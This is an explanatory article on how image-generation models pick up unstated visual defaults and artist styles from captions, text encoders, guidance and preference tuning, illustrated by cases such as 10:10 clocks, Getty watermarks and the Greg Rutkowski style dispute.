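# Unlabelled Associations in Image-Generation Models: Artist Styles and Cultural Connotations

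## How image generators learn from captioned pictures

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, both from 2022, brought the technique to a wide public, and it is now an everyday tool. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's users alone generate 4 billion images a week.

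Image generators learn from large collections of pictures, each paired with a text called a caption (or label). A caption usually describes very little of what its picture shows. Even so, a trained generator may imitate an illustrator's brushwork, put a bride in white or set a clock's hands at ten past ten when the prompt mentions none of these features. An *association* is a model's tendency to add a visual feature that its input text does not mention. If the feature has a cultural, social or emotional meaning, the association is called a *connotation*. How associations form depends on what captions contain and on the quantity that training minimises.

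### What captions leave out

The captions used to train the first open models came from the web. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset whose subsets trained Stable Diffusion. The team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, which is text a page supplies for when an image doesn't load or a blind visitor uses a screen reader. An existing model then scored how well each text matched its image, and the team discarded low-scoring pairs. This removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. The filter measures whether a text fits its picture, which is a much weaker requirement than describing it. For example, a search of the finished dataset for an armchair that looks like an apple returns a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair".

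Web authors write alt-text for their own purposes. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) notes that a portrait's alt-text may name the sitter and the photographer but not describe the clothes, pose or background. The study's human raters gave alt-texts an average of 2.9 on a scale of 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) lists what alt-texts commonly omit: the sink in a kitchen, the number, position, colour and size of objects, and any writing in the picture. Some alt-texts hardly describe the picture. One of the paper's examples, a photograph of a quilt with an iron on it, came with the words "is he finished...just about!"

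Suppose a painting captioned "a wizard" shows an old man with a long white beard, a pointed hat and a staff, with a stone tower behind him at dusk. The caption omits these details of the picture's *content*, meaning what it shows. It also omits the *style*, meaning how the picture is made, which here includes visible brushstrokes, a muted palette with one bright light, a low viewpoint and an off-centre figure. The caption leaves out the painter's name and the fact that the hat and tower belong to a European fantasy tradition. Style and content can overlap (dusk is both a time of day and a choice of colours), but much of the later argument about artists depends on the distinction.

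### From caption to predicted noise

Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*: it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. Its neural network learns to do this by estimating the noise added to real pictures. One training step with the wizard painting works as follows.

A tokenizer splits the caption into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; "a wizard" probably gives two. A network called the *text encoder* turns the tokens into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together for similar items. An autoencoder compresses the painting into a smaller grid of numbers, the *latent*. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this compression to save computation; it drops detail too fine for the eye to see and keeps the rest. The training program then picks a random noise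 level and mixes that much random noise into the latent. The image network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption's embeddings, and estimates the noise. It takes in the embeddings through *cross-attention*, which lets each region of the picture draw on the tokens in different proportions. The training program then adjusts the image network's weights slightly to reduce the error in the estimate.

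The error, or loss, has this form for Stable Diffusion in Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (with lighter notation here):

L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² ], where zₜ = √αₜ · z + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

- z is the latent of the clean picture, and ε is the random noise, a grid of the same size.
- t is the step, which sets the noise level. The number αₜ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise) as t rises.
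- zₜ is the noisy latent that results from the mixture.
- c stands for the embeddings of the caption.
- ε̂ is the image network, whose output is the predicted noise.
- ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences over every number in the grid.
- E is the expected value, in practice an average over many pictures with their captions, noise samples and steps.

The caption enters this formula only as an input. An image classifier works the other way round: its target is the label, so it gains nothing directly from features that do not help to predict the label. Here the target is the noise, and the noise covers the whole picture. Solving the second equation for ε shows what a good estimate requires:

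ε = (zₜ − √αₜ · z) / √(1 − αₜ)

The network already has zₜ and t, so the only unknown on the right is z, the clean picture. Estimating the noise therefore means estimating the picture, including the beard and the brushstrokes. Because the loss is a squared error, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is an average of the training pictures, weighted by how well each matches the noisy latent and the caption.

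The caption's influence on this average depends on the noise level. With little noise, the outline of the hat is still visible and the network only has to sharpen it. With heavy noise, the latent gives almost no information, and the best estimate is close to the average of all pictures with similar captions. Suppose that nine in ten pictures captioned "a wizard" show a white beard. Predicting pale values below the face will then reduce the network's average error, so the network will learn to do so even if no caption contains the word "beard". The same holds for a palette or a way of handling paint, because the sum of squares does not distinguish style from content.

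The network also trains on pictures without captions. Segalis and colleagues blanked the caption in a tenth of their examples, and so did the developers of a current Chinese model, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). In those examples the network receives only the noisy picture, but the loss function is the same.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) provides direct evidence that models learn more from the loss than captions state. It examined the internal activity of Stable Diffusion, which had trained only on flat images, and found a representation of relative depth and of the boundary between object and background. This representation appeared in the early denoising steps, and altering it changed the finished picture accordingly. Captions rarely state how far away things are, so the network presumably learned depth because it helps to predict pictures.

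However, a network of limited size may never learn a feature that is rare or covers a small part of the picture, because such a feature has little effect on the average loss. The network also cannot learn detail that the autoencoder discards.

### CLIP and the frozen text encoder

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with texts. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for texts. Each training batch holds N pairs (they used 32,768), which give N × N possible combinations of an image with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely the directions of two embeddings match) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N²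 − N false ones. This produces a shared space in which a text lies near the pictures it tends to accompany. The text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and accepts at most 76 at a time. Common words have their own token, as does the video game Fortnite, while rarer names are split into several.

Associations can form here too. The embedding of "a wizard" has to lie close to the embeddings of whole pictures of wizards. If most of those wizards have beards, an embedding that also lies near other bearded figures will tend to do better. This training arguably rewards a narrower range of features than the diffusion loss does, because a feature matters only as far as it helps distinguish one picture in the batch from the others.

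Rombach and colleagues had originally trained the text encoder jointly with the image network. Stable Diffusion instead used CLIP's already trained encoder and froze it, keeping its weights fixed while the image network learned. Freezing saves computation. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, notes that a frozen encoder's output for a given caption never changes, so its developers could compute the embeddings once for the whole dataset. The generator's associations therefore come from two rounds of training on different data, and those the text encoder learned from its own 400 million image-text pairs are present before the image network's training begins.

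### What changed by 2025 and 2026

Much of the best-known evidence on associations concerns Stable Diffusion models from 2022 and 2023. Current generators differ from these models, though not much in the loss. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading systems now train with flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction between noise and picture instead of the noise alone. The loss is still a squared error over the whole latent, so the argument about beards and brushstrokes also applies to them.

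The text encoders have changed more, from CLIP to T5, a language model trained on text, and then to general-purpose language models, many of which also accept images. FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs (2025) released in November 2025, uses a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, compared with 63 million in CLIP's basic text encoder. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a frozen Qwen3-VL. Such encoders bring in a great deal from their earlier training, including associations from text that had no accompanying pictures.

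Captions have also grown longer, because machines now write most of them. For DALL-E 3, in 2023, Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model to describe background, colours and style as well as the main subject, and used its output for 95 per cent of the training captions. Training on such captions can change a model's associations. When asked for "a pizza near a pineapple", the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 put the pineapple on the pizza, but a version that Segalis and colleagues retrained on similar captions put it beside the pizza. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that the developers of the first Qwen-Image explicitly separated style from content by storing "Image Style" in a different field from the description of the scene.

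Machine-generated captions can also be wrong or incomplete. One of Segalis and colleagues' generated captions called a motorcycle a Benelli where the alt-text had called it a Ducati. Stable Diffusion 3's developers kept half of the original captions because a model trained only on synthetic ones might forget concepts outside the captioner's knowledge. An artist's name is a plausible example. Qwen-Image-2.0, by contrast, uses "knowledge captions", which add background information that is not visible in the picture.

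Training on long captions can make it harder for a model to follow short prompts. Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on long captions, and it scored 0.17 on GenEval, a benchmark of short requests for particular objects, colours and positions. The score rose to 0.73 when a language model first expanded each request into a paragraph. Many systems now rewrite prompts in this way before the image network receives them, and the rewriting itself adds features the user didn't request. The Qwen Team deleted lighting, texture, layout and background from detailed descriptions, then trained its rewriter to put them back. In an example from OpenAI's current developer guide, a user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the revised prompt adds "a warm, heartwarming style". If the picture has that style, the image network may simply have followed the revised prompt.

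### Three senses of "absent from the labels"

A feature can therefore be unlabelled in several senses. The later sections treat three of them separately because each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

A feature may be absent from the user's prompt, as when someone types "a wizard" and gets a beard. This is the easiest claim to establish, because researchers can generate many pictures from the same prompt and count the beards. The count doesn't show whether the training captions mentioned beards, and thousands of them may have read "bearded wizard". Chefer and colleagues broke down Stable Diffusion's picture of a painter into the vocabulary items that contributed to it and found "Monet" among them, although the prompt did not name him. When they removed "Monet", the painting in the picture disappeared. Here too, the training captions may have linked painters with Monet explicitly.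 If a system rewrites prompts, researchers also have to check whether the revised prompt mentions the feature. Users can often avoid an unwanted feature by specifying what they want instead, such as a clean-shaven wizard.

A feature can be *absent from the captions of the images that show it*. For beards, this would mean that the training pictures contain beards but their captions don't mention them, so the model must have learned the feature from the pixels. Researchers can't establish this from generated pictures. They have to search the captions or train a model with captions they control. LAION-5B is public and can be searched, but Zeng and colleagues point out that most leading models, even those with downloadable weights, come without their training data. The remedies are up to the developer, who can write fuller captions or change the mix of pictures.

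A name can be absent from the image network's training captions but known to the text encoder. If no caption contains the name Gandalf, but the encoder learned it from other data and places it near "wizard" and "grey beard", the image network can still draw a passable Gandalf. Showing this requires both searching the captions and testing the encoder, for instance by measuring which texts lie near the name or by training the same image network with a different encoder. Removing pictures of Gandalf from the image network's data would not remove the link, because the link is in the encoder's weights. The dispute over the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, whose name was a popular addition to Stable Diffusion prompts, is largely about this possibility.

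## How unlabelled features become defaults

A prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified, so the generator has to fill in the rest. What it usually draws for an unspecified feature is its *default*. Many defaults probably begin in the training data, where a feature often appears in pictures with a certain caption. The model then draws that feature for prompts that resemble the caption. The sampling method can make the feature far more common in the output than in the training data, and tuning after the main training can replace one default with another.

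### From shares in the data to shares in the output

Suppose that pictures captioned "a wizard" come in three styles, A, B and C, which make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of them, and that no caption mentions style. Under heavy noise, the network's estimate averages the three styles, but the finished picture has only one. Chance details of the starting noise make one style a slightly better match, and each denoising step strengthens that match. Over many pictures, a perfectly trained model would return the styles in the same proportions as the training data. Someone who requested four pictures of a wizard would get all four in style A about 13 per cent of the time.

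In practice the output is usually less varied, largely because of *guidance*, a sampling method that exaggerates the prompt's effect. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with a blank caption. (This is why developers blank some captions during training.) The sampler then combines the two estimates:

ε̂(guided) = w · ε̂(zₜ, t, c) + (1 − w) · ε̂(zₜ, t)

The number w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 the second term vanishes and the prompt has its ordinary effect. At w = 3 the sampler takes three times the estimate with the prompt and subtracts twice the estimate without it. This moves the picture away from what the model would draw without a prompt. Guided pictures usually look better but vary less.

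In theory, guidance aims at a distribution proportional to p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w), where x is a whole picture. If the styles differ only in how common they are, the same rule holds for styles:

share of s in the output ∝ p(s|c)^w × p(s)^(1−w) = p(s|c) × [p(s|c) / p(s)]^(w−1)

Here p(s) is the share of style s among all training pictures, whatever their captions. Let A, B and C make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of those. With w = 3 the result is:

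| Style | Share among wizards, p(s\|c) | Share among all pictures, p(s) | Ratio | Weight | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.6 × 3² = 5.4 | 97% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.3 × 0.75² ≈ 0.169 | 3% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.1 × 0.25² ≈ 0.006 | 0.1% |

Although style A has only a 60 per cent majority in the data, almost all the wizards in the output are now in that style, and a request for four wizards would produce all four in style A about 88 per cent of the time.

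Guidance favours whatever is distinctive of a caption, which need not be what is most common, so the ratio column matters more than which style is in the majority. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of wizard pictures are photographs and 40 per cent are fantasy paintings, while among all pictures the shares are 60 per cent and 5 per cent. With w = 3, about 98 per cent of the output would be fantasy paintings, so a minority style would become the default.

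These figures are idealised. The rule for styles leaves out everything else about the pictures; in a full calculation, a style would gain extra weight if its wizard pictures differed sharply from its other pictures. Guidance also doesn't sample from the distribution it aims at. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sampler applies the formula separately at each noise level. Adding noise to two distributions and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying them first, so every step introduces a bias. In a test on simple artificial data, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) found that guidance of strength 5 made the samples too narrow and moved some to places where the original data were sparse. The estimate without a caption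 is also poor in practice, since models draw much worse pictures without a prompt.

Departures from the formula can also produce defaults. Pfrommer and colleagues chose prompts for which the model FLUX-Klein-9B, without extra guidance, split almost evenly between two versions of a picture, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. Under the formula, guidance would not change these proportions if pictures in general also split evenly. They generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at every guidance strength and used a vision-language model to sort them. One version became more common as guidance increased. As they had predicted from their theory, it was the version that the sampler produces when the starting noise has no coarse structure to decide the layout. The other version still appeared even under strong guidance. A lopsided output is therefore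 weak evidence that the dataset is equally lopsided.

### Clocks at ten past ten

Watch advertisements usually show ten past ten. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* explains that sellers have long known that buyers find this hand position attractive, and that most analogue watches in an online image search show it. A seller's caption presumably names the watch but not the time, which would make the position of the hands an unlabelled feature in the sense of the previous section.

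The 10:10 default is as strong in current models as in older ones. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 commercial models on 7 October 2026, asking for three identical clocks in each picture. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 per cent of the pictures (69 per cent for the 20 current models and 62 per cent for the 32 older ones). Individual models differed widely. On a second platform, Google's Nano Banana Pro set 54 of 54 dials to 10:10 and Flux.3 set 53, while Ideogram 4.5 set only 2 and GPT 2.5 Sunburst set 8.

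Cazzaniga also asked for clocks set to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. With the times in digits, the 20 current models got all three clocks right in 34 per cent of the pictures and set all three to 10:10 in 21 per cent. Describing the position of each hand in words did no better (30 per cent right), but attaching a drawing of the three dials raised the success rate to 75 per cent. Two OpenAI models, GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst, drew every requested time from text alone. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 put every dial at 10:10 whether or not the prompt gave a time. With the drawing attached, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine of its pictures right, so it could draw other times but did not follow written requests for them.

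Older open models do worse on a stricter test. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) counted a clock as correct if both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested time, which is one minute for the minute hand. Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 all scored below 1 per cent. The team then trained a small set of added weights for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on artificial clocks that covered the whole dial, and gave the model the angles of the hands as numbers. Accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 per cent, depending on who or what read the clocks. The image network can evidently learn to place the hands, but the experiment changed both the training pictures and the form of the request, so it doesn't show which had held the model back.

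Advertisements would explain the default well, because the advertising convention is older than the generators, the time is otherwise arbitrary, and models from many companies share the default. But Cazzaniga acknowledges that the study's design does not identify the origin of the bias. To identify it, researchers would have to count the times shown on clocks in a model's training pictures, or train one model on advertisements and another on clocks with evenly spread times.

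Clock hands appear only in pictures of clocks. If all those pictures have "clock" in their captions, the ratio p(s|c) / p(s) in the guidance formula is the same for every time of day, so guidance should leave the proportions of the data unchanged. When a model draws all 54 dials at 10:10, either nearly all its training clocks showed that time or something besides co-occurrence strengthened the default.

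### The Getty watermark

The cause of one unrequested feature, the watermark, is on record. Getty Images, a picture agency, puts a grey translucent banner with its name over the photographs on its website, and its subsidiary iStock does the same. From August 2022, users of Stable Diffusion found distorted copies of these watermarks in generated pictures. Getty sued Stability AI, which develops the model. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) sets out evidence that outside researchers rarely get, including messages between Stability's staff.

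The two sides' technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion generates the watermark because it was trained on pictures that carried it, and that the likelihood of the mark appearing in an output depends on the prompt and on how often the mark appears in the training data. The mark probably had to be on many different pictures with different captions. If the training data had repeated a single watermarked picture many times, the model would have memorised the whole picture instead of the mark alone.

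The captions of such pictures describe the scene. One caption from Getty's site describes Barack Obama reviewing troops at a ceremony for François Hollande, and mentions neither Getty nor a watermark. When Getty's team used it as a prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.2 produced a picture with a watermark. Some other captions may have named the agency, but the model did not need the agency's name in the prompt to produce a watermark.

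Certain phrases were especially likely to produce watermarks. In September 2022, Stability's chief executive received a warning that any prompt containing "vector art" would very frequently produce a repeated iStock watermark. In Getty's experiments with versions 1.2 to 1.4, "vector art" produced iStock's watermark and "news photo" produced Getty's, which matches what the two sites sell. Neither phrase literally refers to an agency, but in the model each had become associated with a supplier's watermark.

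This example is stronger than the clocks because Stability changed the data and the output changed too. Version 1.1 was apparently trained without a watermark filter. Version 1.2 was trained further from it, with a filter that removed pictures judged more than 50 per cent likely to have a watermark, but it still produced watermarks. During the development of SDXL in early 2023, one employee wrote that half of the data had watermarks. A colleague reported that an early version of SDXL produced a watermark in every other picture, while a later version had produced none so far. The judge found that staff had meanwhile removed watermarked pictures from the training data. After SDXL's release, Getty's team tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from it and from version 1.6, and failed every time. Additional experiments for another part of the case produced one watermark from SDXL and three from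 version 1.6.

The versions also differed in other respects, and the judge had to infer how thorough the final filter was. But there is hardly any other explanation, because a specific company's banner could only have come from pictures that displayed it. The watermark can therefore be traced to the data, while for most other defaults such a cause is only plausible.

The evidence doesn't show how common the watermarks were. The experts said Getty's experiments proved that watermarks could occur, and agreed that the prompts probably overstated how often they did. Stability ran its own tests with 1,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users and 525 from users of Getty's image generator. Of about 6,100 pictures from version 2.1, only one had visible watermarks, two in all, and both were very distorted. In ordinary use watermarks appeared only occasionally, and they became something like a default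 only for phrases such as "vector art".

The High Court of Justice concluded that at least one British user of versions 1.2 to 1.4 would have come across both marks, and at least one user of the 2.x versions would have come across Getty's. It found no such evidence for SDXL or version 1.6. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty won on trade marks only to this extent, and the judge refused Stability permission to appeal that part. She allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy of its pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in late 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear that appeal.

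### Caption counts and reversed prompts

The watermark is a single feature with a clear origin. Lovering and Pavlick (2023) looked for a general relation between training data and output in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*. They counted subject-verb-object combinations, such as "dog chasing a ball", in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model can draw that scene, but it drew two dogs when asked for "ball chasing a dog".

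A language-processing program extracted combinations of subject, verb and object from about a tenth of the captions, some 134 million sentences. The study then generated a photograph for each of about 769 combinations, and five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear regression related the ratings to the logarithms of the counts from the captions.

Among combinations whose reverse never occurred in the captions, each tenfold increase in frequency was associated with a 0.31 increase in the rating. Of the 26 prompts whose combinations occurred more than 100 times, 18 scored at least 0.75, the threshold for success.

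A reversed prompt swaps the subject and object of another, as "ball chasing a dog" does with "dog chasing a ball". When a prompt never occurred in the captions but its reverse did, Lovering and Pavlick found that the frequency of the reverse had no significant effect on the prompt's ratings. The roles of the individual words mattered more. Ratings were lower for prompts whose subject appeared more often elsewhere as an object. Captions often mention balls that someone throws or chases, for example, but rarely a ball that does anything. When both orders occurred in the captions, a frequent reverse lowered the ratings of the more common order but had no significant effect on the rarer one.

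Here the prompt states the arrangement and the model draws something else, so the study measures how strongly a default persists despite an explicit request. Unlike the clock studies, it uses actual counts from the training captions, but it still shows only a correlation. Scenes that captions mention often are also more ordinary, and may be easier to draw or recognise for other reasons. Experiments that change the captions give better evidence of a cause. In the one described earlier, Segalis and colleagues rewrote the captions and retrained the model, which then stopped putting the pineapple on the pizza.

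In a later note, Lovering writes that reinforcement learning has apparently helped newer models with such prompts, though the underlying problem probably persists in less obvious forms. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finished pictures that meet some standard, which adds a source of defaults that counting captions would not reveal.

### Defaults from human preferences

Many developers tune a generator on human preferences after its main training. People see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices as a score, then adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher. Some methods skip the scoring model and train directly on pairs of better and worse examples. Güzelant and colleagues used a method related to one of these, Diffusion-DPO, to stop their model from confusing the hour hand with the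 minute hand. Without human judges, their program paired each correct assignment of angles to the hands with a swapped one, and rewarded the model for reducing its denoising error more under the correct assignment.

A calculation in the manner of the wizard example shows how tuning can change a default. In a common formulation, the tuned model's output follows

share of s after tuning ∝ p(s|c) × exp(r(s) / β)

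where r(s) is the average score of style s, and β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. Suppose that raters prefer style C to A, and C to B, three times out of four, and have no preference between A and B. In the usual model of such choices, C's score is then higher by ln 3, about 1.1. With β = 0.5, tuning multiplies C's weight by 9. The shares of A, B and C change from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to about 33, 17 and 50. The rarest style among the wizards has become the most common, although the training pictures and their captions are the same as before.

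The raters need not have thought about style at all. They only chose the picture they liked better, so their choices can leave the feature unlabelled, as the captions did.

Taste can also influence defaults before the main training, through the choice of pictures. The High Court of Justice lists subsets of LAION-5B with "aesthetics" in their names among the datasets for Stable Diffusion, and Lovering and Pavlick note that version 2.1 trained on pictures with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. The score is a model's prediction of how much people would like a picture. Filtering by it changes p(s|c) itself, so even a default that matches the training data exactly may reflect the preferences of the people whose ratings trained the filter.

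Tuning could create a default in this way, but to show that it did so in a particular product, researchers would need to give the same prompts to the model before and after tuning. Outsiders can't do this with models that companies offer only as a service. Cazzaniga cites an experiment in which watches set to 10:10 produced a more positive emotional response. If people who rate generated pictures respond in the same way, tuning would reinforce a default that the advertisements had started. Without the before-and-after comparison, researchers couldn't tell from the finished pictures how much of the default came from the advertisements and how much from tuning.

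### Loops of pictures and captions

A study in the journal *Patterns* made defaults visible by letting them accumulate. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected an image generator to a model that describes images (Fortune, 2026). The generator drew a picture from a prompt, the second model described it, and the generator drew a new picture from that description, in a repeating loop. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) identifies the models as Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA. One starting prompt was about a person alone in nature who finds an old book of exactly eight pages in a forgotten language.

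When image generators and describers worked in a loop, each picture being described and the description used to generate the next, the pictures settled on about a dozen motifs, including atmospheric cityscapes, grandiose buildings and pastoral landscapes. This happened whatever the starting prompt, even with more randomness in the settings. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* also reports that the result held for longer prompts and across four generators and four describers. In loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds, but some switched abruptly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later.

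The mechanism probably resembles a game of Chinese whispers. Each description omits most of the picture, and the generator fills the gaps with its defaults. The next description may mention those defaults, which then become part of the prompt. An unusual detail, such as the number of pages in the book, is permanently lost the first time a description omits it.

A small bias in each round is therefore enough. Suppose a picture without a city has a 2 per cent chance of turning into a cityscape each round, and a cityscape has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning back. After 100 rounds, about 84 per cent of the loops would show a cityscape, and in the long run 95 per cent would. Any process with fixed probabilities of this kind ends up with the same proportions regardless of where it started. So it is less surprising than it sounds that the prompts stopped mattering, and the motifs that remained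 are the more informative finding.

Hintze attributes the motifs largely to dataset bias, because the models trained on millions of images whose common subjects are the things people take pictures of. This fits the results, and the agreement between different models supports it, but it is still an interpretation. A loop combines the defaults of two models, so its results can't separate the effect of co-occurrence in the training pictures from the effects of guidance, preference tuning or the describing model's tendencies. The motifs also don't show what a generator draws for a single prompt, since a request for an old book may well produce an old book in the first round.

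## Artists' names and invented words in the text encoder

When a prompt for a clock doesn't give the time, the model fills in a default. Someone who types "a castle by Greg Rutkowski" is requesting a style, but nothing in the name describes that style, so the model needs a learned link between the name and a look. As in the Gandalf example, the link could come from training the image network or from training the text encoder. Rutkowski's name is the best-known test of which one it is. It had a strong effect in the first versions of Stable Diffusion and very little in version 2, which uses a different encoder.

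### 93,000 prompts and 15 captions

Rutkowski is a Polish illustrator who paints fantasy scenes in a classical style for games such as Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. According to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that tracked over 10 million images and prompts from Stable Diffusion. Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer. Many of Rutkowski's pictures were online in high resolution, and he had added English alt-text himself. His name probably also became popular because Disco Diffusion, an earlier generator, offered it as an example prompt.

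Rutkowski's name was much rarer in the captions than in prompts. Willison's *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* describes a search tool that he and the technologist Andy Baio built for part of Stable Diffusion's training data. Among 12 million captioned pictures, they found only 15 that mentioned Rutkowski and 73 that mentioned James Gurney, the painter of the *Dinotopia* books and another favourite in prompts. Thomas Kinkade, the most frequently mentioned artist, was named in 9,268.

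The image network probably had more of Rutkowski's work to learn from than the figure of 15 suggests, because that count comes from a small sample. The sample held about 2 per cent of the 600 million pictures used in the last stages of training and 0.5 per cent of the 2.3 billion used at the start. If his name were equally common throughout, about 750 captions in the smaller set and 2,900 in the larger one would mention him. Both estimates may be too high, because the sample contained only pictures with high aesthetic scores, and polished fantasy paintings are probably more common among those.

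Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* that Stable Diffusion models begin to imitate a face or an art style after training on 200 to 600 pictures of it. They also found that only about 60 per cent of the pictures whose captions mention a person or style actually show it. On that basis, 750 captions would correspond to about 450 real examples, and 2,900 to about 1,700. Rutkowski could have been above the threshold, so the low count in the sample doesn't prove that the encoder supplied his style.

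Verma and colleagues estimated the threshold by comparing artists who were rare in the training data with artists who were common in it, because retraining a model many times would have cost too much. This assumes that nothing else affected both how often an artist appeared and how well the model imitated them. But artists who are common in Stable Diffusion's data were probably also common in the data for OpenAI's CLIP, so the comparison can't separate what each network contributed.

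### How a name reaches the image network

To imitate an artist named in a prompt, the text encoder has to turn the name into an embedding that differs from those of other names, and the image network has to turn that embedding into the artist's colours and brushstrokes. If either step fails, including the name won't reproduce the artist's style.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, studied this route with causal tracing. This method corrupts the model's input so that the picture loses the style, then restores the original activity of one layer at a time to see which layer brings the style back. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, restoring a single layer of the text encoder brought the style back, while in the image network the effect was spread over many layers. The team found no such layer in the text encoders of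 SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5.

They then looked for where the image network takes in the artist's style. They gave most of the cross-attention layers a prompt with the artist's name, and gave a few a prompt that asked only for "the style of painting". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two neighbouring layers was enough to remove the artist's style, while in SDXL it took three of the 70 layers.

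These experiments show that a name influences the image through a few identifiable parts of the model, including the text encoder, but not which training data created the link. An encoder layer could pass on just the name, which the image network learned to interpret from its own training captions, or it could pass on associations that were already complete when the image network's training began.

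### Why the name stopped working

Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out in November 2022, and users soon noticed that "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer gave the expected result. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced that OpenCLIP, an encoder developed by LAION (the organisation behind LAION-5B), had replaced OpenAI's CLIP. It also announced that the image network had been trained on a different subset of LAION-5B, filtered to remove adult content.

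*Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, in The Decoder, reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied that the company had restricted prompts with artists' names or removed artists' works from the data. He said the new model responded differently to artists' names because its encoder was trained on different data: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not." He gave The Verge the same explanation but was less willing to discuss whether the company wanted to avoid lawsuits, according to *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022). A company could choose a new encoder partly because it responds less to living artists' names and still truthfully deny having filtered anyone out.

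Mostaque's explanation fits the two steps described above. Version 1's image network was also trained on LAION's pictures, so if those contained few works by Rutkowski, OpenAI's encoder is a plausible source of the model's ability to imitate his style. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this directly, because the company never published CLIP's training data. Outsiders could only try names one by one. Image Synthesis Style Studies, a public database from August 2022, recorded which artists' names CLIP and Stable Diffusion appeared to recognise.

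Some press reports instead suggested that Stability AI had removed Rutkowski. A headline on the news site Decrypt described him as having been removed from Stable Diffusion and brought back by AI artists. Harrison Dupré covers the same story in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed*, but her text is more careful than the headline. She writes that Stability AI had weakened users' ability to imitate particular artists, and that this fell well short of removing his work from the training data. The "guy" in the headline had trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights that teaches an existing model a new subject or style, because the effect of Rutkowski's name was "mostly gone".

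In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) scored how close generated pictures were in style to the real works of 96 artists. Stable Diffusion 1.4 captured the styles of Rutkowski, Ruan Jia and Amano, but version 2.1 did not. The researchers suggested that Ruan Jia, Amano and three other artists had been left out of the training data or removed from the finished model. They treated Rutkowski's removal as already reported, citing Decrypt.

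The scores are good evidence that the style disappeared, but not of why, because a new encoder that gives Rutkowski's name an uninformative embedding would lower his score just as much as deleting his pictures would. Somepalli and colleagues don't consider the encoder, and they rely on Decrypt, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the press reports.

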